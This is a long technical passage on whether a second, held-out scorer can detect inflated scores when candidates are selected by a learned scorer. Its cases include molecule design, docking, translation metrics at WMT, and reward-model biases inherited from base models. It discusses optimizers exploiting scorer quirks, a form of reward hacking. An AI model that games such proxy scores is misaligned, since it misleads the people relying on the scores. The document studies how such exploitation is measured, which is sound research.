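Ordinary disagreement between scorers seems to explain the lag in the model control score less well than the lag in the data control score. On held-out molecules, the difference between the optimization score and the model control score did not grow with the optimization score, but during the search it did. That would fit the search exploiting one forest's quirks to some extent, with an effect too small for such wide intervals to detect.

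The evidence supports the weaker of two conclusions that Langevin and colleagues state. In the introduction, they write that the gap is not due to a failure of the search. When they discuss the results, they claim only that ordinary disagreement between the two scorers could account for the whole gap, and they concede that the search programs may still exploit biases.

Renz and colleagues blame the search for the inflated optimization scores, while Langevin and colleagues blame classifiers trained on too little data. They disagree less about how far to trust the scores. If a search finds an EGFR molecule with an optimization score of 0.55, neither argument gives a reason to believe that score. The cause still matters for fixing the problem, since a better search program won't help if the classifier is at fault.

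A gap between the two scores doesn't prove that the selector is wrong. Each half of the data has only 18 active molecules, so whole families of active compounds could be present in one half and missing from the other. The selector might then identify an active molecule that the data control can't, which would make the control score too low. Only activity measurements can settle this, and the held-out sets contain too few active molecules to do so.

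### Two tasks on which the classifiers agreed

If ordinary disagreement caused the gap, removing the disagreement should close it. Langevin and colleagues built two tasks to check this.

For a new protein, ALDH1, they made the two halves of the data nearly identical. They selected 173 molecules with a common core, matched structurally similar ones into 18 active pairs and 46 inactive pairs, and put one member of each pair in each half. The other 45 molecules formed the held-out set. For JAK2, they kept the earlier data but changed the forests, using 200 trees instead of 100 and requiring at least three training molecules in each final branch instead of one. The larger minimum makes it harder for a tree to memorize single molecules.

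The classifiers now agreed closely on held-out molecules. When the researchers ran the same three search programs, the control scores rose with the optimization score, and no major gap appeared.

This is decent evidence for their explanation, but they also changed the starting point. Renz and colleagues started their searches from a random sample of ChEMBL, whereas the new searches started from the held-out molecules. Those molecules resemble the training data, which might be part of why the gap shrank.

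The ALDH1 result also shows how easy it is to make an evaluator agree with the selector. Two forests trained on closely similar molecules make many of the same errors, so some errors that were private to one forest become shared. The source of the data makes shared errors more likely. Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025) audited the collection that supplied the ALDH1 molecules in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*. They found 323 pairs of closely similar active ALDH1 molecules divided between its official training and validation sets. Langevin and colleagues made their own split, so this leak doesn't directly affect their result. But when similar molecules are so common, a held-out molecule is often a slight variation on a training molecule, and agreement about it is a weak test.

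The molecules were often poor. On ALDH1, the language model wrote some with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds, which the researchers describe as highly unlike drugs. Agreement between the optimization and control scores did not prevent this. The forests predict only activity, so their prediction for an unusable molecule isn't necessarily wrong. But if target quality means usefulness as a drug, the forests shared a large error.

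### Applying the test to best-of-n

For best-of-n, the test compares the winners with unselected answers that have the same selector scores. Plain best-of-n should always pass, because it picks winners by selector score alone. A shortfall therefore points to a faulty comparison. The unselected answers may come from other prompts or another language model, or too few of them may have selector scores near the top of the range.

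Pooling answers from different prompts can easily cause a false alarm. Suppose both models' scores average 2 on an easy prompt and 0 on a hard one, with the same spreads as in the earlier normal example. A winner on the hard prompt with a selector score of 2.5 should get about 1.9 from the evaluator. But most ordinary answers with a selector score of 2.5 come from the easy prompt, where they are only slightly above average and get about 2.4 from the evaluator. The prediction from the pooled answers is therefore about 2.3, and the winner wrongly appears to fall 0.4 short. Subtracting each prompt's average from both scores before pooling avoids this. Langevin and colleagues didn't have this problem because each of their proteins amounts to a single prompt.

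The test is more informative when training changes the language model, as it did in Anthropic's experiment, where the train and test scores agreed at first and diverged later. One could check whether the policy had begun to write a new kind of response by comparing its responses with ordinary ones that have equally high train scores. If the test scores of the policy's responses fall further below their train scores than those of the ordinary responses do, regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation.

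The test can't detect shared errors, because they are already part of the expected score.

### Errors common to both halves of the data

Chemistry data contain at least one likely source of shared error that a random split can't remove. Laboratories have their own styles and favorite proteins, and a classifier can use the style as a clue. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, trained a model to guess from a molecule's structure which of 1,815 prolific ChEMBL authors had published it. Its top five guesses included the right author 60% of the time.

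They then trained a second model to predict activity from only those author guesses and the name of the protein. It ranked an active molecule above an inactive one 65.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a similar model given the structure. Using both kinds of information raised the figure only to 65.8%.

The result is a little less striking than it sounds, because the author guesses come from the structure and preserve much of it. Blevins and Quigley reconstructed many structural features from the guesses alone, so the second model may have learned some chemistry indirectly. Still, a classifier could clearly do about as well by recognizing who tends to work on which protein.

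A random split puts molecules from the same laboratories in both halves. If the selector gives a high score to anything that looks like the work of a group known for EGFR inhibitors, the data control will probably do the same. Blevins and Quigley recommend splitting by author instead, so that each laboratory's work is in only one half. Preference data could similarly be split by annotator.

Both halves can also contain similar wrong labels. Langevin and colleagues list several "active" DRD2 molecules whose activity or mode of action they consider questionable. If similar mistakes occur throughout a dataset, the classifier trained on each half learns them.

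### Laboratory tests of high-scoring molecules

Measuring the activity of many designed molecules is expensive, so Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023) simulated the measurements in *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, starting from Renz and colleagues' code. A neural network assigned every molecule a "true" activity against a simulated protein, and the researchers trained predictors on a small sample of these values. Even predictors with excellent estimated accuracy led to final selections with many false positives. The simulated protein may be easier or harder to predict than a real one, so we can't infer from this result how common false positives are in practice.

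In *Generative and reinforcement learning approaches for the automated de novo design*, Korshunova, Huang and colleagues (2022) did test real molecules, again for EGFR. They guided their search with the average prediction of five random forests, trained on five overlapping portions of one ChEMBL dataset. The averages clustered near 0 and 1, which the researchers attribute to the shared training data.

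Fifteen of the commercially available predicted actives dissolved well enough to test. Four of them inhibited EGFR by more than 40% at 1 micromolar, but one of these was too weak to count as active by the cutoff used for the training data. Five similar molecules that the forests had predicted to be inactive were all inactive, but this is weak evidence that the forests can tell actives from inactives. If the four actives were distributed at random among the 20 molecules, all four would be among the 15 predicted actives 28% of the time.

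The failures had in common a large chemical group at one particular position. Every molecule with such a group there was inactive, including those the forests had predicted to be active. A sixth forest trained on the same dataset might well have made the same mistake, and a high control score from it would then have been falsely reassuring. Korshunova and colleagues did not compute a control score, so we can't tell from their experiment how many failures one would have caught.

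#### Rescoring the winners of a very large selection

The nearest chemical equivalent of best-of-n is docking, in which a program fits each molecule from a fixed library into a model of a protein and estimates how well it binds. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) describes the limitations of a score used only for ranking as serious but relatively contained. But according to *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), rare molecules that "cheat" the scoring function can come to dominate the top-ranked results as libraries grow.

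Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) describes a screen of 1.71 billion molecules against the bacterial protein AmpC, with laboratory results for more than 1,400 of the top-ranked molecules. The researchers rescored top-ranked molecules with FACTS, a method that treats the surrounding water differently. When they plotted one score against the other, the molecules formed two groups, with most of the real inhibitors in one of them. Of the 268 molecules outside that group, 262 showed no activity.

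They then made and tested 128 high-ranking molecules that nobody had tested before.

| FACTS result | Molecules tested | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a likely artifact | 39 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 89 | 51 (57%) |

This is strong evidence that a second scorer can expose bad winners. In the normal model, the evaluator's scores for winners with similar selector scores form a single bell curve, so a separate group far below the rest suggests a distinct kind of error. An average gap would hide this group, but anyone checking best-of-n with a held-out reward model can look for it by plotting the winners' scores individually.

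Agreement between the two scores was much less conclusive than disagreement. Of the 89 molecules that FACTS did not flag, 38 were inactive. The earlier AmpC results suggest that FACTS missed an even larger share of failures there. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) counts 247 real inhibitors among 1,293 high-ranking AmpC molecules tested, which leaves 1,046 failures. If these are largely the same molecules, FACTS flagged only about a quarter of the failures.

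The results depended heavily on the second scorer. On the 128 new molecules, a more compute-intensive method called GBMV caught at most 24 artifacts and wrongly flagged 9 real inhibitors. A third method, which simulates binding in much more detail, caught 37 and flagged no real inhibitors.

A scorer can also be very different from the selector and still be a poor judge. The 2026 co-folding study used two neural networks, Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3, to separate real AmpC inhibitors from failures. Boltz-2 ranked a real inhibitor above a failure 68.1% of the time and AlphaFold 3 did so 60.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the original docking score. Docking had already picked these molecules, so its scores varied less among them, which should if anything have favored the networks. On the dopamine receptor D4, an earlier version of the study, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding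 across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, found that Boltz-2 and docking did about equally well, at roughly 71%. AlphaFold 3 scored the 205 real hits and the 336 false ones almost the same, so a low score from it would have given little reason to reject a molecule.

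## Machine translation: a different metric checked against human ratings

Translation researchers also use a learned score to choose among many samples, and they regularly pay people to rate the results. They can therefore compare a second scorer's scores for the chosen translations with human ratings, a kind of check that chemists can seldom afford. In translation research, scorers are called metrics. A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations, so it closely resembles a reward model.

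### Two ways to choose among samples

Quality-estimation reranking is best-of-n with a metric such as CometKiwi as the selector. The metric scores each candidate translation using only the source text and the candidate.

Other metrics compare a candidate with a human translation, called a reference, which doesn't exist when a system is translating something new. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the other candidates as stand-ins. In the common version that Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, describe, the score of candidate h is

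score(h) = (1/n) · Σ u(h, s),

where the sum runs over all n candidates s, and u(h, s) is the metric's score for h with s as the reference. Suppose a metric gives 0.8 for candidates A and B, 0.4 for A and C, and 0.5 for B and C, whichever of the two is the reference. Ignoring each candidate's comparison with itself, A averages 0.60, B 0.65 and C 0.45, so B wins. The method is expensive, because 128 candidates require 16,384 comparisons per sentence.

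MBR decoding favors consensus among candidates, which adds a source of error that reranking doesn't have. If most candidates mistranslate the same word, a candidate with that mistranslation scores higher. An evaluator that uses a human reference won't reward a mistranslation for being common, but it may well share the selecting metric's other errors.

### The assumption behind using another metric

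Translation researchers knew that they couldn't fairly evaluate outputs with the same metric they had used to select them, so the careful ones reported a different metric. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works only if the two metrics have no residual correlation after accounting for their agreement with human judgment.

A second learned metric may not be independent of the one used for selection. Many learned metrics are trained on the same human ratings, collected by WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Many also start from some version of XLM-R, a network pretrained on text in about a hundred languages. Two metrics can therefore share annotators and a family of base models even if different teams built them.

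Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) test the assumption in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, in 14 language pairs. Each metric selected one translation per sentence, and every metric then scored every set of selected translations. The results form a grid with a row for each selector and a column for each evaluator. The baseline is greedy decoding, which produces a single translation by always taking the most probable next token.

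In one row, the selector is CometKiwi23-XXL, a very large quality-estimation metric.

| Evaluator | Relation to the selector | Greedy | Selected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XXL | Same metric family, similar size | 82.3 | 86.6 | +4.3 |
| COMET22 | Same metric family, older and much smaller | 85.2 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| chrF | Unrelated; counts character sequences shared with a reference | 57.2 | 51.7 | −5.5 |

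The gain shrinks and then turns into a loss as the evaluator becomes less like the selector. This would be expected if XCOMET-XXL shared many of the selector's errors, but it isn't proof, since the three metrics use different scales and the ones less related to the selector may be noisier.

All the gains in this grid are relative to greedy decoding. A greedy translation is usually better than a random sample, so selection can improve a good deal on the average candidate and still only match the greedy translation.

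### What human raters found

Kovacs and colleagues then had people mark the errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, with one rater per segment. The usual scoring for this kind of annotation deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error, up to a maximum of 25.

Selecting with a single metric brought no overall gain over greedy decoding. Learned metrics overestimated the quality of the selected translations, even when a different learned metric had selected them. A 4.3-point rise on XCOMET-XXL therefore probably overstates the improvement. If the true gain over greedy decoding was close to zero, nearly all of the rise came from errors that XCOMET-XXL shares with the selecting metric.

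"No overall gain" does not rule out a small gain. If the difference in penalty between two translations of the same segment has a standard deviation of five points, the standard error of the average difference over 2,400 segments is about 0.1 points. The study could easily miss an improvement of 0.2 points, which is equivalent to one fewer major error in every 25 segments. It is unlikely to have missed a large improvement, unless the raters had biases of their own.

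An ensemble of metrics did bring a significant gain. It ranked the candidates by each metric and selected the one with the best average rank, which avoids having to put the metrics on a common scale. The result fits Google's experiment with 25 reward models, in which averaging several selectors reduced the effect of errors specific to each. But the ensemble makes evaluation harder, because every metric in it was used for selection, and any unused learned metric is probably related to at least one of them.

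### A second grid

Pombal and colleagues built a similar grid with 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model. They call the problem metric interference. These are some of their results for English to Chinese, where the effects were strongest, using MBR decoding to select the translation. Higher is better on every metric shown.

| Evaluator | Greedy | COMET selects | BLEURT selects | BLEU selects |
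|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 | 87.17 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 | 72.79 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 | 81.08 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 | 86.82 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 | 42.99 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 | 44.34 |

CometKiwi and xCOMET scores rose when either COMET or BLEURT, another learned metric, selected the translations. But COMET and BLEURT each scored the other's selections slightly lower than greedy translations. Their scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75, so even a fairly strong correlation between selector and evaluator doesn't guarantee a measured gain over greedy decoding. In the other three language directions, all the learned metrics gave higher scores to translations selected by a learned metric than to greedy ones.

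Selecting with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference, didn't raise the BLEU score. Selection used the other candidates as references, while evaluation used a human translation, and choosing candidates that overlapped more with the other candidates didn't increase overlap with the human translation. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points despite the same change of reference, plausibly because COMET rewards some features of a translation whatever the reference is. Another learned metric can reward the same features.

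According to an earlier study of ordinary translation systems, a COMET gain of this size, over one point, implies that people would prefer the leading system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too high when COMET was also used to select the translations.

The average scores don't show how often COMET and chrF disagree on individual translations. When Pombal and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Tower model with the 7-billion-parameter one, both decoding greedily, the two metrics agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. When they compared COMET-selected translations with greedy ones, the metrics agreed for about 63%, and in roughly 33% of cases COMET rose while chrF fell. They see this as a distortion caused by interference, but some of the disagreement must have existed before any selection, as in the molecule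 experiments.

Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, two language models prompted or trained to act as judges, showed the same pattern in Chinese-to-English translation. Each scored the translations it had selected much higher than greedy translations, and scored those the other had selected slightly higher. COMET and chrF scores fell whichever judge selected the translations.

### Does a falling chrF score show real harm?

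chrF has no training data or base model to inherit errors from, so one could trust the chrF column over the others and conclude that selection by learned metrics makes translations worse.

But chrF is also biased, because it compares a translation with one human wording and penalizes correct translations that are worded differently. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, found that MBR decoding with BLEURT produced translations whose wording was further from the output of beam search, a standard method that looks for a highly probable translation. Professional translators rated the MBR translations significantly better, so quality can improve even as word overlap with standard output falls.

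chrF is also a weak guide to quality in general. Kovacs and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with their human scores. Pombal and colleagues suggest that word-overlap metrics may be biased against a learned selector. In the terms of the normal model, chrF's errors would then correlate negatively with the selector's, so its score would understate the winners' quality instead of overstating it.

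Still, chrF doesn't always fall when a learned metric is used for selection. In another experiment, Pombal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation examples chosen from 10 million. Choosing them with CometKiwi instead of at random raised the model's chrF from 24.4 to 26.6 and its BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2. The improvement was presumably large enough to show up on any reasonable metric. So a fall in chrF is a reason to look at the translations, but it doesn't establish that they got worse.

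In the study by Kovacs and colleagues, the result from human ratings lies between the rise in XCOMET-XXL and the fall in chrF. Averaging the two metrics would have given the right answer only by luck, because nobody knew beforehand how biased each one was.

### WMT's rankings, 2024 to 2026

WMT runs a yearly competition for translation systems. Its organizers have used automatic metrics for a provisional ranking and human raters for the official one, so the competition repeatedly tests held-out metrics against human ratings.

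To minimize bias, the organizers in 2024 chose two metrics with different architectures and base models: a version of MetricX built on Google's mT5 and a version of CometKiwi built on XLM-R (*Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, 2024). According to Pombal and colleagues, Tower-v2, an entry that had used COMET for MBR decoding, came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics but not by human ratings. A change of base model was evidently not enough to remove the bias.

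Pombal and colleagues then measured how well various metrics ranked Tower-v2 against its competitors. Their measure compares the confidence a metric's scores give that one system beats another with the confidence human ratings give. A perfect match scores 1, and guessing scores roughly 0.5.

| Evaluator | All competitors | Strongest competitors only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, the selecting metric | 0.828 | 0.678 |
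| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

Replacing the selector with another learned metric didn't improve the ranking at all, and chrF, the least related metric, did far worse. This test measures only ranking, not how much of COMET's inflation the other metrics removed. A metric can remove some of the inflation and still misrank the system, or make more mistakes about its competitors.

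The researchers propose a correction called MintAdjust, which learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that no metric helped to select. It then replaces the winners' actual COMET scores with its predictions. This removes error specific to COMET but keeps any error that also raises the other metrics. MintAdjust's advantage over COMET was correspondingly small, at 0.8278 against 0.8277 for all competitors and 0.685 against 0.678 for the strongest. One variant reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 compared on the same data, so the winner's curse probably inflates that figure somewhat.

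#### Five metrics in 2025

For 2025 the organizers used a wider mix of evaluators, combining three trained metrics with two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025). They warned that the ranking might still favor systems that rerank their output, because learned metrics correlate highly with one another and some teams had used the same judging method as a reward.

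The warning was justified. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by automatic scores in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also rated. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human ratings put it level with the best in only three of those 15. It was still a strong system, and the best small open model in 10 language pairs.

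The organizers tentatively attribute Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead to reinforcement learning rather than reranking. Its developers trained it on scores from XCOMET-XXL and from a judge built on DeepSeek V3. The ranking used different but similar evaluators, including a smaller XCOMET model and other language models given the same prompt as the DeepSeek judge.

The English–Czech results include a clearer case of reranking. Laniqo, a 9-billion-parameter system, used MBR decoding and quality estimation. The organizers ran TowerPlus-9B, a model of the same size, without reranking.

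| System | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | 69.9 | 66.1 |
| TowerPlus-9B | 0.605 | 0.505 | 75.8 | 65.8 |

Human scores for Laniqo and TowerPlus-9B were practically equal, but the trained metrics put Laniqo far ahead of TowerPlus-9B and even ahead of Gemini, the best system by human ratings. GPT-4.1 made neither mistake, though it underrated Laniqo slightly relative to TowerPlus-9B. Laniqo's developers also fine-tuned their model, so reranking may not explain the whole difference, and a single annotator supplied the Czech ratings. Even so, a gap of more than 20 points between Laniqo and Gemini is too large to blame on an annotator's whims. Changing the kind of evaluator helped more here than adding another trained metric would have. (Judges have shared errors too, which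 is why some researchers use panels of them.)

#### Egyptian Arabic

Selection probably contributed little to the largest error in the 2025 ranking. The organizers asked for translations into Egyptian Arabic, but many systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. Metrics that don't take the target language as an input would probably fail to detect this.

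| System | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 0.644 | 0.345 | −6.0 | 69.6 | 3.7 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | −8.5 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 84.1 | 77.0 |

All three trained metrics ranked these systems in almost the reverse of the human order, although MetricX and CometKiwi were built by different companies on different base models. GPT-4.1 got the order roughly right, perhaps helped by a prompt that named the target language, but it gave 75 out of 100 to translations that people considered nearly worthless. Command A, given the same prompt, scored Shy-hunyuan-MT at 76.3 and its own translations at 75.8.

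A reranker that drew some candidates in each variety could have made this error worse. Nothing in CometKiwi's input would have led it to favor the Egyptian ones, and neither XCOMET nor MetricX would have revealed the mistake afterwards. Metrics can share an error of this kind without sharing a base model if none of them receives the information needed to avoid it.

For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced that it would not publish a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics. It also planned to have people evaluate every submitted system except obviously broken ones, instead of using metrics to choose which systems people would evaluate.

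## Llama and Gemma reward models trained on the same preferences, 2026

Translation metrics differ in several ways at once, so it's hard to tell how much of their shared error comes from a common base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* isolates the base model's influence by comparing reward models built on Meta's Llama language models with ones built on Google's Gemma, while keeping the preference data fixed. The two groups scored words about personal achievement and words about relationships differently, and training on the same 77,000 preference pairs did not remove the difference.

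### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model can score any text, so if the answers are short enough, it can score every possible one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, called exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in a model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. Many of these are word fragments, emoji or bits of code, but the ranking is complete and doesn't depend on which answers are sampled.

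The study applied the method to ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Two came from the same developer, who had trained them on the same preferences. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the Llama-based model to "freedom".

Across all pairs of reward models, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens. When Christian and colleagues added developer, size and leaderboard position to the regression, leaderboard position had nearly all of the explanatory power. In the best-fitting version, its coefficient was 0.69 and the base model's was 0.05. However, the two factors overlap, since the three largest Gemma models were 2nd, 3rd and 5th on the leaderboard and three of the Llama models were 10th, 11th and 12th. Ten models are too few to separate the factors cleanly,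 so the low coefficient doesn't show that the base model hardly matters.

### Agency and communion

To measure the difference between "love" and "freedom" more systematically, several of the same researchers used lists of agency and communion words. Agency words, such as "success", "ability" and "freedom", concern the pursuit of individual goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships with others. Psychologists had compiled and validated the lists to study how people write, for example in letters of recommendation.

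The researchers scored these words with ten leading reward models on 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording. For each model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words in each list.

On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. This suggests that the differences depended on the question, because a model that simply favored certain words would have scored them higher on every prompt.

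The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks were normally distributed, a random result from the group with the higher average would exceed one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a great deal. The difference is easier to see among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most for selection. On average, the top ten for a Gemma-based model contained five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for a Llama-based model contained 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words at the top, so they tilt toward agency only relative to Gemma-based models.

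A second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher than Llama-based models did on positive prompts and lower on negative ones, as with communion. But for each of authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of prompt, so the difference may have little to do with what the models treat as good.

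These comparisons also don't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### The same difference before any preference training

If the tilt comes from the base models, it should appear in the probabilities they give to words. A test of this used 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. As answers to the positive prompts, Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency nouns higher than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions.

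They also searched for the largest differences without using the word lists. When developers fine-tune a language model to maximize a reward while penalizing drift from its starting point, the ideal result gives each answer its old probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward. Working backwards, any two language models define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first into the second:

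implicit reward for answer y = constant + k · (log q(y) − log p(y)),

where p and q are the first and second models' probabilities for y, and k is a positive number. In practice, very rare tokens dominate this difference. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion, the log difference is 6.9, though neither model would ever write the token. The researchers therefore multiply the log difference by the average of the two probabilities:

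weighted score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p).

The rare token's score is now almost zero, while a word whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.44. With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" had the highest score in the shared vocabulary, 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, −0.39, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. These models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

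That makes an accident of one pretraining run an unlikely explanation, although Google's experiment with 25 reward models showed that pretraining seeds alone also affect reward models. It is less clear how the tilt gets into a reward model's scores, and the researchers leave that question to future work. A reward model no longer has the layer that produces word probabilities, so the tilt must survive in the rest of the network.

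### Identical preferences, different base models

Open reward models differ in too many ways to settle the question, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same settings for both, including two passes through the data. They used Skywork's dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs and subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, which has no comparisons in common with Skywork's.

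In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps as the models moved toward each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". The ranks leveled off with a gap remaining about a third of the way through training, before the models had finished their first pass through the data.

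The final gap depended little on the choice of dataset, but it was smaller with larger datasets. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. This is a rough guide, because they plot the remaining gaps without giving a percentage reduction and there appears to be only one run for each setting. That is still several times the number of comparisons used to train WebGPT's selectors.

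Two other results suggest that 100,000 pairs won't always be enough. A reward model built on Qwen leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two at the largest data size. The gap between another developer's Llama-based and Gemma-based models was still large after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that developer's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve the base model's leaning.

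The training method may have helped preserve the tilt in the researchers' own runs too. They used LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of new ones. Training the whole network might remove more of what the base model contributes, but they didn't test this.

### Changing the evaluator's base model

This tilt is an example of an error that the OpenAI and Anthropic splits could miss, because it exists before either model is trained on any preferences.

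An evaluator built on a different base model can reveal the selector's bias, but it also has its own. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job in a distant city. Answer A stresses career and independence, answer B stresses staying near family, and the two are equally good. The scores below are invented.

| Scorer | Answer A | Answer B | Gain from choosing A over an average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
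| Target quality | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Llama-based selector | 1.4 | 1.0 | +0.20 |
| Llama-based evaluator, different preference data | 1.4 | 1.0 | +0.20 |
| Gemma-based evaluator | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.15 |

The Llama-based evaluator agrees exactly with the selector, so it detects none of the selector's error. The Gemma-based evaluator shows a gap of 0.35, which is larger than the selector's actual inflation of 0.20, because its own bias runs in the opposite direction. In the normal model, the residual correlation is negative, so the evaluator overcorrects. The character-overlap metric chrF may do the same with translations chosen by a learned metric.

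The scores alone don't show how much of the 0.35 comes from each model. Adding a third base model wouldn't resolve this either. A Qwen-based evaluator might well agree with Gemma here, but a tendency to favor communion in two base models isn't evidence that people want more of it. Showing that would require human ratings of such answers.

It is also unclear how large this effect is in practice. Christian and colleagues didn't run best-of-n or have one family's reward models score the responses the other's selected. Most prompts have little to do with agency or communion, and a one-word answer leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes good full-length responses from bad ones. They also searched for high-scoring strings of several tokens and found similar patterns, but many of the strings were ungrammatical and unlike anything a language model would normally write.

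### Tests on full responses

Evidence from tests of ordinary responses is more mixed on how much the base model matters. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested several recent reward models for known biases. Two, both from Skywork, had the same training procedure but different base models. A third, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the same base model as one of the Skywork models but different training.

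| | Skywork, Qwen3 8B | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the correct math answer is wordy | 13.9 points | 7.5 points | 25.0 points |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer | 23.7% | 30.8% | 58.3% |
| Correlation between score and length among 64 answers to a prompt | +0.07 | +0.13 | −0.06 |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer expresses doubt | 23.1 points | 27.1 points | 22.6 points |

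On the first three measures, the two Skywork models are closer to each other than the two Llama-based models are. Changing the training made more difference than changing the base model, and it reversed the sign of the correlation with length. There is only one comparison of each kind, and the training procedures may differ in more than their preference data.

Fein and colleagues also tested for sensitivity to style. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable a response was under that model than under the other nine, then correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Both Skywork models gave higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and lower scores to those typical of the older Llama 2. Across the ten language models, the two Skywork models' sets of correlations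 had a correlation of 0.92 with each other, compared with 0.54 for the two Llama-based reward models. Here too, most of the pattern seems to come from training.

*RewardBench 2* reports that reward models rank responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher. This preference matters less in best-of-n, where all n answers normally come from one language model. A bonus that applies equally to all of them can't change which one wins, so the preference can affect the result only through differences in style among the answers.

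The base model affects accuracy on particular kinds of question more than it affects average accuracy. *RewardBench 2* reports the best reward model for each combination of base model and training data. Among models trained on the same combined dataset, the best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 73.3% accuracy on the benchmark, and the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 72.8%. But the Qwen-based model did 9.9 points better on math and 9.8 points worse on safety. A Qwen-based evaluator could therefore catch some of a Llama-based selector's mistakes in math while adding mistakes on safety. The accuracy figures don't show how often both models fail on the same question.

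Comparing model families can't reveal errors that all of them make. The last row of the table probably shows one. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, all three reward models became much more likely to score a confident wrong answer above it, and the increases were similar. Switching the evaluator from Llama to Qwen would hardly expose this error.

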